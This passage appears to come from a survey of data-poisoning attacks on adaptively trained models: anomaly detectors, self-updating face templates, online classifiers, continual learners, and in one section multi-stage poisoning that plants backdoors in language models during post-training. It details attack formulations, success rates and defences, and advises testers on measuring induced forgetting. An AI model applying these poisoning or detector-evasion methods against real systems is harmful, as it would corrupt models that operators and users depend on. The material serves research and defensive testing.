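These multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose pattern never changed. Nelson used it because the real Abilene data varied so much that PCA often performed badly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Nelson argues that the detector does best on steady traffic, so it should be no safer on real traffic. That is plausible, but it also means the rise from 3.67% to 50% was measured on a detector that worked better than it would have on the real network.

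Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures variation. PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE uses the median distance from the median, which stays bounded as long as fewer than half the values are corrupt. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as PCA on clean data, and after a one-week attack it missed about half as many floods as PCA did. When the chaff grew by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than half. Attacks in which the chaff grew faster were most effective after a few weeks and then weakened, because ANTIDOTE rejected an increasing share of the chaff.

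However, the attacker had designed the chaff to fool PCA. The scheme that worked best against PCA worked worst against ANTIDOTE, perhaps only because it was designed for PCA. Nelson left open how well ANTIDOTE would withstand an attack designed for it.

### Face templates that update themselves

Some face-recognition systems update their stored record of a user, called a template, as the user's appearance changes. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) applies Kloft and Laskov's analysis to a system whose template is the average of ten images. In the paper's scenario, an attacker holds a series of printed faces up to the camera, each a little less like the victim and more like the attacker. Eventually the attacker can log in with their own face.

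The simulations covered all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim among 40 people. With a fixed window, most attacks replaced the victim's template completely after 10 to 20 images. By the linear rule $i/n$, the attacker's face was one to two radii away, where the radius is the distance within which the system updates. The attacker could get in before the template was completely replaced. The system was set to accept impostors about 1% of the time, but it accepted the attacker 10% to 20% of the time after five images and, for most victims, about half the time after ten. The victims had little trouble logging in after five images but were often locked out after ten. A template that averaged all past images took many more images to replace, although the attacker's chances still rose noticeably after the first few.

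No honest images arrived during these attacks to move the template back. Honest use might not have helped much, because the update threshold was so strict that, for most people, none of their own test images passed it. A strict threshold shortens each of the attacker's steps, but it can also block the honest updates that limit the total shift. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), reported that the attack also worked with several templates per person, with other matching methods and when the attacker knew less.

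These early systems used simple image features. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes attacks on recognition systems built on deep neural networks. The attacker knows the network but not the victim's template, has one photo of the victim, and wears coloured glasses that change how the network represents the face. The system adds every accepted image to the template and never discards the old ones. An attack succeeds if the system then accepts at least half of the images of the attacker without the glasses. The table shows the success rates for FaceNet, one of the three networks tested.

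| How the system compares a face with the template | After 1 poisoned image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average of stored images | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The same, with more weight on recent images | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance to the nearest stored image | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Giving recent images extra weight works like a higher learning rate, and it made the attack much faster. Comparing a face with the nearest stored image left the system even more vulnerable, because no averaging dilutes the poison and a single accepted image can extend the boundary by up to a full radius.

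The system rarely rejected the victims more often during the attack than before, so monitoring false alarms wouldn't have revealed it. This is consistent with Kloft and Laskov's limit, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, because every update during the attack came from the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues had more success checking whether successive updates kept moving in the same direction, which detected over 99% of attacks within two poisoned images.

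The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network from the system's. Success after ten images fell to around 15%, mostly because the system rejected the poisoned images. The glasses were also digital edits to photographs. A real pair would have to work through a camera under varying light, which should make the attack harder.

### Later tests on neural networks

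Neural networks can be harder to shift gradually than a mean. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tests industrial control system detectors that use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal sensor signals and raises an alarm when its error is too large. The attacker again feeds in signals that move step by step from normal behaviour to the attack. On synthetic data, small attacks succeeded, but larger ones always raised an alarm, either on the poison or on a clean validation signal. Industrial detectors commonly model many short, overlapping stretches of a signal. At one of the positions tested, neither of the two attack algorithms found a way to hide any significant attack from a detector with this design.

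Two algorithms failing doesn't prove the attack is impossible, and few others have tried. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that corruption during training has had much less direct study in this field than evasion. For deep learning in general, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research.

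Protecting a model against forgetting may make it more vulnerable to poisoning. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that keeps learning and replays earlier activity to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Its designers acknowledge that replay makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

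## Accounting for attackers who plan ahead

Except when the model is a running mean, an attacker may do more damage by planning the whole sequence of poisoned examples together than by choosing them one at a time, so an estimate of the damage based on one-at-a-time attacks may be too low.

### Optimising a whole stream

Wang and Chaudhuri treat the attack on an online classifier as an optimisation problem. The attacker takes an honest stream of $T$ examples and looks for the altered stream $S$ that solves

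$$\max_{S}\; f(w(T))$$

subject to three conditions: $S$ differs from the honest stream in at most $K$ places, every example lies in the admissible set, and each $w(t+1)$ follows from $w(t)$ by online gradient descent. In the fully-online setting, the attacker maximises the sum of $f(w(t))$ over all steps instead.

Attackers who poison a fixed dataset can simplify the problem by using the known equations that the trained weights satisfy because they minimise the total loss. The final weights of online gradient descent satisfy no such equations, because they depend on every step.

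The attacker can still compute the effect with the product of matrices $J(t)$ given earlier. For a logistic classifier with a regularizer of strength $\lambda$, each matrix is

$$J(t) = \bigl(1-\lambda\,\eta(t)\bigr)I - \eta(t)\,q(t)\,x(t)\,x(t)^{\top}$$

where $q(t)$ is largest, at 1/4, when the classifier is undecided about $x(t)$. The first term shrinks every earlier change slightly. The second shrinks it further in the direction of the current example. By the chain rule, multiplying the earlier product, $\partial w(T)/\partial x(i)$, from the left by $\partial f/\partial w(T)$ gives the gradient of the harm with respect to the example at position $i$.

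The attacker works backwards from the last step, multiplying by one matrix at a time and reusing each partial product for the position before it. A single backward pass gives the gradients for the whole stream, in time proportional to $Td^2$ for $T$ steps and $d$ features.

The error rate is a poor target for this search because it changes only in jumps. A search that maximises the logistic loss instead can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label. Wang and Chaudhuri solve this by flipping the labels of a separate validation set, then looking for a stream that trains the classifier to fit the flipped labels.

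The attacker also has to decide which examples to change. There are about $10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 positions out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri try three shortcuts:

- In the incremental attack, the attacker repeatedly finds the example with the largest gradient and changes it a little, until $K$ different examples have changed.
- In the interval attack, the attacker tries runs of $K$ consecutive examples, optimises each run and keeps the most harmful one.
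- In the teach-and-reinforce attack, the attacker spends a share $\alpha$ of the budget at the start of the stream, to teach the wrong classifier, and spaces the rest evenly. With $K = 40$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, that means the first 30 examples and then every 37th.

They tested these on four two-class problems: synthetic points in two dimensions, handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, sandals and boots from a similar collection of clothing images, and spam. The image data had only 50 features after compression. One baseline attacker flipped labels at the start, at the end or at random. Another computed poisoned points with a method for fixed datasets and put them at random positions. Neither did as well as the best of the three online attacks. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final model, while teach-and-reinforce did the most over the whole run. All three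 were less effective on the synthetic points.

### Early and late attacks

The online attacks worked best against learners whose learning rate decayed fast, in proportion to $1/t$. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could choose when to attack, and attacked these learners at the start of the stream, before the rate had shrunk. The earlier calculation started the attack after 1,000 honest points, when the rate was already tiny. That is why a true average, whose rate is also proportional to $1/t$, needed about 53,600 poisoned points for a shift that took 400 at a constant rate.

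Their fast-decaying learner also isn't a true average. Suppose the learning rate is $c/t$ and each update shrinks earlier changes by a factor of $1 - a/t$. Then the weight of example $i$ in the final model is roughly

$$\frac{c}{i}\left(\frac{i}{T}\right)^{a}$$

In a true average, $a = 1$, so $i$ cancels and every example counts equally. Wang and Chaudhuri's rate is $\eta_0/(\lambda t)$, so $a = \eta_0$ if only the regularizer shrinks earlier changes. They set $\eta_0$ to 0.2 for spam and 0.1 for the other data. With $a = 0.1$ and 400 examples, the first example counts more than 200 times as much as the last. The real ratio is smaller because later examples also shrink earlier changes, but the attack positions suggest that early examples still dominated.

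So a shrinking learning rate protects the learner against late attacks but leaves it vulnerable to early ones. This happened even though the classifier's initial weights came from offline training on separate clean data, because the learning-rate schedule began at its highest value and the first few examples could overwrite those weights. An operator who restarts the schedule after each release probably makes the model vulnerable to early attacks again each time.

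When the learning rate was constant or decayed slowly, changing examples late in the sequence worked best only for damaging the final model. To damage every model along the way, the incremental and interval attacks mostly changed examples near the start, although the incremental attack spread its changes more widely on the image data.

### Poisoning as a control problem

An attacker who can't see future examples can't solve Wang and Chaudhuri's problem directly. Zhang and colleagues recast it as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model one step at a time. The state at step $t$ is the current model $\theta(t)$ and the honest example $z(t)$ that has just arrived. The action is the example $a(t)$ that the attacker gives the learner in its place. The learner then updates the model to $F(\theta(t), a(t))$, and the next honest example arrives at random.

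Each step has a running cost, for instance

$$g(t) = \mu\, h(\theta(t)) + \lVert a(t)-z(t)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is low when the model does what the attacker wants, and $\mu$ sets how much that matters compared with keeping the changes small. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$ per step.

To compute the best policy, the attacker needs the distribution of honest data. They don't know it, so they estimate it from the examples seen so far. They then plan a sequence of actions, carry out only the first, and plan again with the new example added. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after each action lets the attacker correct bad forecasts.

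Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by relying on an estimate. Let $\delta$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, and let running costs lie between 0 and $g_{\max}$. Planning with the estimate costs the attacker at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, g_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

more than planning with the true distribution. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrong forecast misjudges all future costs, and the other because the error recurs at every step.

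This bound is loose. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $9{,}900\,g_{\max}\delta$, but the discounted total can never exceed $100\,g_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 1%. For honest data drawn from a fixed collection, the finite-sample version needs roughly 13,600 observations per distinct example to bring $\delta$ that low. These numbers are no reason for an operator to feel safe, because the attackers in the experiments needed far less data.

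In the simplest experiment, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, which lay at −1 and 1. Its estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and 3. The table shows the attacker's total cost over 500 steps.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No changes | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Replans at each step, looking 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
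| Uses a policy learned in advance by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The replanning attacker achieved 99.6% of the reduction available to the clairvoyant attacker, while the greedy attacker achieved 11%. The replanning and clairvoyant attackers both made large changes early to move the model quickly, then needed only small ones to hold it in place.

The pattern was similar on ten tasks with real data, five with logistic classifiers and five with clustering. In several tasks, the planners' running total rose above that of no attack during the first 50 steps and fell below it later. A replanning attacker who looked 80 steps ahead matched the clairvoyant one on all seven tasks where the computing time limit allowed it. On the other three, the limit allowed only 20 steps, and the learned policy did better. The limit was 24 hours for 300 examples on a 12-core processor,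 or nearly five minutes per example, which is too slow for most busy streams. The learned policy avoids this delay because it trains once, before the attack. It also doesn't need a formula for the learner's update rule.

### A critical attack strength

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) finds that accuracy can collapse abruptly as an attack gets stronger. In the paper's model, a "teacher" function gives the correct numerical label for each input, and a "student" function of the same form learns from the stream. The attacker moves each label a fraction $a$ of the way from the correct value to the value given by a target function. Larger fractions incur a larger penalty, which is scaled by a parameter $C$, so the strength of the attack is $1/C$.

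For a linear student trained on very large batches, the outcome is easy to derive. The student ends up a share $a$ of the way from the teacher to the target, so the attacker's running cost is proportional to

$$(1-a)^2 + C a^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 1/(1+C)$. Suppose the attacker wants every label reversed. The student's final weights are then $1-2a$ times the correct ones. At $a = 0.49$ they have shrunk to 2% of their proper size, but every prediction still has the right sign and accuracy is 100%. At $a = 0.51$ every prediction has the wrong sign. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 0% as $C$ drops below 1.

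An operator who monitors only accuracy would see no warning before the collapse, even though the size of the model's outputs would have been shrinking all along.

Attackers rarely control every label. If they can change only a share $\rho$ of each large batch, the critical value of $C$ falls from 1 to $\rho$. With $\rho$ = 10%, the formulas imply that the attacker must move each label they control five times as far as the distance between the correct value and the target. That's possible when labels can be any number, but not when they can only be "spam" or "not spam". With two-class labels like these, the attacker must control at least half of the data to carry out the same attack.

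Small batches make the attacker's job easier. For a greedy attacker and batches of $P$ examples, the average student ends up this share of the way to the target:

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{P}{P+2}\,C}$$

When examples arrive one at a time, the average student reaches the halfway point at $C = 3$ instead of 1, so a weaker attack succeeds. This is because the attacker can tailor the change to each example, whereas in a batch the attacker must use one value of $a$ for all the examples. An attacker who can set $a$ separately for each example has the same advantage at any batch size. With small batches, the student's weights fluctuate, so average accuracy declines more smoothly.

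Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker did nearly as well as a clairvoyant one, unlike Zhang and colleagues'. The difference seems to come from calibration. Both attackers look only one step ahead, but Margiotta and colleagues' gives the harm at that step a large extra weight to account for the lasting effect of the change. The best weight was close to the number of steps the model takes to forget an update, which was about 50 in their linear experiments. A greedy attack that does poorly may therefore just not have been tuned.

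They also tested the greedy attack on real images, using undefended models. These were a logistic classifier and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and two larger networks on small colour photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. In the larger networks, only the last layer kept learning, and it had ten inputs. Accuracy collapsed in every case once the attack exceeded a critical strength, though this strength differed between the networks.

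### Preparing the model for one damaging batch

An attacker can also keep accuracy steady on purpose, until a single update ruins the model. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, call this accumulative poisoning. When a model trains on a batch $B$ with learning rate $\eta$, its loss on clean validation data changes by approximately

$$-\eta\;\nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla L_B$$

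In a healthy model the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so their inner product is positive and training lowers the loss. The attacker uses many updates to move the model to a place where the gradients strongly oppose each other. Each preparatory batch must push the weights towards that place while resembling the update that clean data would produce closely enough to preserve accuracy. One ordinary training step on the final batch then sharply raises the loss.

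Pang and colleagues call this last batch the trigger batch. Unlike a backdoor trigger, which causes errors on chosen inputs, it is training data that damages the model for everyone. The batch can even consist of clean examples.

In their best-known result, a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single step, after 1,000 preparatory updates. The experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send gradients to a central server. The attacker wrote the gradients directly, which gives much more control than altering images.

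Pang and colleagues also tested gradient clipping, in which the learner scales down any gradient longer than a set limit. The table shows accuracy after the final step in the same simulation. The middle column gives the lowest accuracy among several versions of an attack that used one poisoned batch and no preparation.

| Limit on gradient length | One poisoned batch, no preparation | Clean final batch after preparation |
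|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without clipping, the attacker doesn't need to prepare, since one huge gradient reduces the model to guessing among ten classes. Preparation helps when the learner clips loosely. The tightest limit stopped most of the damage, but clipping also slowed learning from clean data. On MNIST, an attack with 200 preparatory steps cut accuracy to 22.5%, and to 51.3% under a tight limit on each component of the gradient. The unprepared attack left accuracy at 98.3% under that limit.

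When the attacker could alter only the images, the effect was much smaller. A single poisoned batch lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1 to 3 points. With preparation, the drop was usually 3 to 12 points, but some of the larger drops required raising the learner's momentum setting, which an attacker who can only write to the stream couldn't do. In the most effective version of the attack, altering a tenth of the images during preparation still lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

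Pang and colleagues compared the accumulative images with ordinary poisoned ones on four anomaly scores, and the accumulative ones looked more normal. They don't report what share a working detector would have caught. Their attacker plans around a particular final batch from the start, so the attacker has to supply that batch or know which honest examples it will contain.

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the image attack and found a larger effect. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the preparation and to 50.4% after the final batch. The first drop is more than ten points, so an accuracy monitor could have detected the attack in time to stop it. Gradient clipping kept final accuracy at 75.1%, and the paper's defence, which compares the current model's outputs with an older model's, kept it at 77.3%.

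### Larger models and realistic access

Most of these experiments used small models. Wang and Chaudhuri's had at most a few dozen features, Zhang and colleagues cut theirs to 30 or fewer, and the largest network trained in full was Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, a small image classifier by current standards. Large models may be no safer, because computing gradients through a long training run has become more practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies the same chain-rule idea to whole training runs of deep networks. It describes its attack as the first effective one that lowers a model's overall accuracy by altering a small share of the training data. However, the dataset was fixed, and the method first modifies the training procedure so that small changes in the data have smoother effects. An attacker usually can't make that modification.

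In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by poisoning more than one stage of training, though without optimising each example. The models learned first from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.5% of the relevant data in the first stage and 1% in the second gave an attack success rate of 100%. Poisoning only the second stage, at 1.5%, gave 92.8%, and poisoning only the first gave 0%, because the clean second stage suppressed the backdoor. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, but it shows that a poisoned stage can look harmless when tested alone and still contribute to a later attack.

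Model size had a mixed effect. When Sanderson and colleagues replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning from a poisoned reward model, the two-stage attack failed on the smallest model but worked on larger ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to random, unoptimised poison depends on both model size and training progress, so a test result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

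The best order for poisoned data also seems to vary between systems. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked better than poison concentrated at the start or the end. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) found that attacks on models that update during a conversation were less successful when the same inputs arrived in shuffled or reversed order.

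Hu and Duan model the poisoning of continual learners as a game between attacker and defender that runs across tasks. They prove that no defence based on regularization can guarantee that the model converges to a good solution if the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts the average of the data. A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, or adds bounded noise that averages to zero. The analysis covers worst cases and doesn't show how quickly a real attacker could do harm.

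The bigger gap is the attacker's access. In all four stream studies, the attacker alters other people's examples, labels or gradients and can see or calculate the model's state at every step. Someone with ordinary accounts can usually only add examples and watch the outputs. None of the four studies measures how much planning helps such an attacker, or whether planning still helps when honest data drift and make the attacker's forecasts wrong.

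## Testing for induced forgetting and blocked learning

Continual learners forget old tasks and have trouble learning new ones even when all their data are clean, so a low score doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. To find out how much of the damage comes from poison, a tester has to record the accuracy on every task over time and compare it with that of a model trained the same way on clean data.

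### Measuring the damage

Let $a(k,j)$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) defines a forgetting score, which is the model's best past accuracy on a task minus its accuracy now:

$$f(k,j) = \max_{l<k}\, a(l,j) - a(k,j)$$

In the invented example below, a model learns three tasks. The tester runs the third task three times from the same starting point, once with clean data, once with random noise, and once with poison as strong as the noise.

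| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 93% | 96% | – |
| Task 3, clean | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Task 3, random noise | 87% | 93% | 94% |
| Task 3, poisoned | 55% | 92% | 94% |

For task 1, the forgetting score is 5 points after clean data and 40 after poisoned data, so 35 points are due to the poison. Random noise would have caused 3 of those points, and the attacker's design accounts for the other 32. Accuracy on task 3 barely changes, so an operator who tests only the newest task would miss the forgetting.

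This comparison needs test examples from old tasks, which many continual learners don't keep. Where privacy rules allow keeping them, a few hundred per task are enough to catch a serious attack. With 200 examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the tester could be sure of a 35-point drop but not of a 3-point one. Results also vary between training runs, so each version needs to be trained several times.

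Many studies instead report backward transfer, the average of $a(T,j) - a(j,j)$ over all the old tasks. It is about −22 points in the poisoned run above, but the average doesn't show that nearly all the damage fell on one task.

Neither measure detects blocked learning, because a model can't forget what it never learned. *Riemannian Walk* captures this failure with intransigence, which is a reference model's accuracy on the new task minus the continual learner's. The original reference model trains on data from all tasks together. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) considers that too strong an assumption and trains the reference only on the tasks seen so far. In a test for poisoning, the natural reference is the same learner trained on a clean stream. If it reaches 95% on the new task and the poisoned learner reaches 70%, the attack has lowered accuracy on that task by 25 percentage points.

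### How new data get past the penalty

EWC penalises changes to parameters that mattered for old tasks, so it may seem odd that data for a new task can erase an old one. But when the new task begins, every parameter is still at its old value $a_i$, and the penalty exerts no force at all. It pulls back only after the parameters have moved. If the new data push on parameter $i$ with a steady gradient $g_i$, the push and the pull balance at a distance of

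$$|\theta_i - a_i| = \frac{|g_i|}{\lambda F_i}$$

The penalty therefore limits how far the data can move the parameters, but the data still determine the direction. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the distance for both poisoned and clean data.

EWC also penalizes changes to each parameter separately. Suppose an old task depends on the sum of 100 parameters, each with $F_i = 1$. If every parameter rises by 0.01, the penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) is only 0.005. But the sum rises by 1, which increases the old task's loss by 0.5, 100 times the penalty. Clean data rarely pushes so many parameters in the same direction, but an attacker can search for data that does.

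A crude way to make a model forget an old task is to mislabel images from that task and add them to the training data for later tasks. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) starts from this idea but leaves all labels unchanged. It makes small changes to images from the new task until the gradient they produce is close to that of the mislabelled old images.

The attacker in these experiments targeted task 1 by poisoning the data for tasks 4 and 5. The table shows the final accuracy on task 1 for rotated handwritten digits. Online EWC is a variant of EWC. Synaptic intelligence (SI) is a similar penalty that estimates each parameter's importance during training. Generative replay uses imitations of old examples instead of stored ones.

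| Learner | Clean data | 5% mislabelled old images | 5% altered new images, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63% | 33% | 56% |
| Online EWC | 65% | 32% | 52% |
| SI | 54% | 21% | 42% |
| Generative replay | 93% | 17% | 83% |

Mislabelling images did far more damage than altering them, but it was also easier to detect. In a separate test on two digits, with 1% of a task poisoned, Liu and Ditzler used a filter to discard the 5% of images furthest from the average of their class. It removed 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the altered ones, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Altered images aren't always this hard to detect, since a different filter caught 58% of them on small colour photographs.

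The figures in the last column are for a white-box attacker who also has the old task's data. Attackers without the model's parameters trained a substitute model on similar old data and often did nearly as well. PACOL has no random-noise control, so any change to the images could have caused some of the smaller drops. With 1% of the data altered, the drop for EWC was 3.5 points, about the same as the margin of error.

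*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) does include that control. The attacker has the model from just before the last of five tasks and the training data for all five. A small network adds noise to the images of the last task. To train this network, the attacker simulates the victim's training on the noisy images, then adjusts the noise to raise the loss on one chosen old task. Another term in the objective keeps the model's outputs on the other old tasks close to what they were.

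On digits with shuffled pixels, EWC's accuracy on task 1 was 90% after clean data, 87% after random noise and 60% after the attack. SI's accuracy was 91%, 92% and 52%. Accuracy on the last task stayed near 96% throughout. The term protecting the other tasks also helped to hide the attack. Under EWC, the other old tasks lost an average of 1 point on clean data, 2 points under the attack with this term, and 7 points under the attack without it.

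The attack was much weaker when each task had its own pair of digits. EWC's accuracy on task 1 was only 43% after clean training, and the attack lowered it to 38%. For SI, attacking task 1 raised accuracy on task 3 from 30% to 42%. If a learner has already forgotten most of a task, an attack can't lower its accuracy much further, so this benchmark is a poor test of the attack.

### Attacking without the old data

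Penalty-based learners usually discard old data, and an attacker may not have it either. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) therefore reconstructs the data from the model. The method starts with arbitrary images and adjusts them until the model confidently assigns them to an old class, while keeping them roughly natural-looking. In a test with EWC, the attack worked about as well with these reconstructions as with real old images.

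The attacker then adds noise to the newest task's images to raise the model's loss on the reconstructions. The attacker needs the model's parameters and the new data, but doesn't need to know which continual-learning method the victim uses. A "reckless" attacker aims only to cause forgetting, while a "cautious" one also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task. The table shows results for three penalty methods after the last of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the average drop in accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points, with accuracy on the new task in brackets.

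| Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 (68%) | 12.2 (58%) | 24.7 (42%) | 29.1 (26%) |
| ANCL | 0.1 (82%) | 3.6 (69%) | 6.2 (54%) | 30.4 (44%) |
| Riemannian Walk | 6.0 (70%) | 25.5 (49%) | 32.5 (47%) | 21.6 (54%) |

Random noise caused more forgetting than the reckless attack on Riemannian Walk, which would look like a success without the random-noise column. The attacks on EWC clearly caused more forgetting than noise, but even the cautious one lowered accuracy on the new task by 26 points. An operator who has a clean test set and knows roughly what accuracy to expect would notice that drop. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the cautious attack on EWC caused 9.5 points of forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by about 10 points.

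Strengthening the penalty isn't a good defence. Abbasi and colleagues found that a higher $\lambda$ reduced forgetting only slightly, while the learner's overall performance fell considerably. This fits the balance calculated above, since the penalty limits learning from clean data as much as from poisoned data.

### Poisoning what the model replays

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) presents an attack on generative replay, where a model keeps training on imitations of data from its old tasks. This replay should protect the model better than a penalty would, but the attack uses the imitations to make it forget. The attacker alters the training data of each task as it arrives, without seeing the model's parameters, the replayed examples or any future task.

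The attack relies on a delay:

1. The attacker mislabels some of the current task's images and adds a faint pattern to each, which varies from image to image.
2. The classifier learns to connect the pattern with the wrong label. It still handles clean images correctly, so tests on the current task look normal.
3. The generative model trains on the same data. It often fails to reproduce the faint patterns, but it does reproduce the wrong labels.
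4. During the next task, the classifier trains on these replayed images, which are now simply mislabelled, and it forgets the old task.

The attack uses a backdoor's method but needs no trigger in the test images. When 25% of the images were mislabelled, accuracy on past digit tasks fell to around 25%, while accuracy on each current task stayed near 100%. At a poisoning rate of 15%, accuracy on past tasks fell to 30%, but at 5% it stayed above 70%. In another run at 5%, the attacker planned the attack on a different type of network from the victim's, and accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. Strangely, this attacker knew less about the victim but did more damage, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

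On small colour photographs, the attack cancelled the benefit of replay, and accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%. Filtering the replayed digits helped a little, but accuracy on past tasks still ended below 50%, even when the filter removed the same share of images as the attacker had poisoned.

The delay matters most to a tester because a forgetting score taken just after the poisoned task would show no effect. The tester has to let the model learn at least one more task before measuring again, and by then the original data may be gone.

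### Blocking new learning

To test attacks on plasticity, Kluss and Bunzel (August 2026) tried six kinds of learning blocker in more than 4,480 runs, half of them on clean data. Their models learn one class at a time. iCaRL and ER-ACE replay stored examples, while DER adds new network components for each class and freezes the old ones. In the table, the "victim" is the class the attacker wants to keep the model from learning.

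| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effect on accuracy for the victim class |
|---|---|---|
| Label-exchange | Gives an earlier class's images the victim's label | Down by up to 62 points on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 |
| Full-tensor-exchange | Replaces an earlier class's images with the victim's, under the earlier label | Down by up to 60 points on MNIST, mixed on CIFAR-10 |
| Attraction-coincident | Shifts the victim's own images towards an earlier label | Near zero on CIFAR-10 |
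| Repulsion-coincident | Shifts the victim's own images away from an earlier label | Near zero on CIFAR-10, with one exception |
| Attraction-preceding | Shifts an earlier class's images towards the victim's label | Mixed on CIFAR-10, and often higher for iCaRL |
| Repulsion-preceding | Shifts an earlier class's images away from the victim's label | Mixed on CIFAR-10, with typical drops of up to 10 points |

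The 62-point drop comes from relabelling an entire class. If handwritten 2s arrive labelled as 9s, the model later has trouble learning what a real 9 looks like. The model also never sees a correctly labelled 2, so a test on clean 2s should expose the attack at once. Another sign is that the label "9" appears before that class has been introduced. Kluss and Bunzel leave attacks on small subsets of the data to future work.

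The two coincident attacks alter the data the model is meant to learn from, so they are ordinary poisoning of the current task. A clean test set for the new class would reveal the failure immediately.

The preceding attacks, which leave the victim's own data clean, gave inconsistent results. After the attraction version, ER-ACE learned the victim class slightly worse in five of eight cases, but iCaRL learned it better in five of eight. The repulsion version lowered DER's accuracy in four of eight cases and raised it strongly in one. It also cut accuracy on the poisoned class by up to 70 points, so the attack wasn't hidden. Kluss and Bunzel have shown that swapping whole classes can block later learning, but not yet that subtle changes can do so reliably.

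### Ordinary image corruptions

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that poison can harm future tasks in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. Their attack uses no optimisation. They assume an attacker who supplies the data for a single task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker applies a standard corruption, such as blur, and leaves every label correct.

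The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, when the attacker blurs images in the third task. In joint training, the model learns from all the tasks' data together. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's outputs, not in its parameters.

| Learner and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, clean | 93% | 94% | 92% |
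| Joint training, one class blurred | 94% | 46% | 93% |
| LwF, clean | 62% | 50% | 64% |
| LwF, both classes blurred | 59% | 40% | 65% |
| LwF, one class blurred | 44% | 42% | 50% |
| EWC, clean | 12% | 20% | 24% |
| EWC, one class blurred | 4% | 17% | 25% |

In joint training, the attack damages only the poisoned task, but in LwF it also lowers accuracy by about 18 points on earlier tasks and 14 on later ones. Blurring one class does more harm than blurring both, even though it alters half as many images. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the model learns to distinguish the two classes by their sharpness, and that this shortcut interferes with later tasks. EWC had already forgotten so much that its results are weak evidence about the attack.

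The attacker has to control at least nearly all the images in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half of the task's classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. Such a high poisoning rate may be realistic if each task comes from a different supplier. The operator may not notice the attack, because the validation images for the new task come from the same poisoned batch. LwF scored well on these images but much worse on clean ones. Testers therefore need a clean test set from an independent source.

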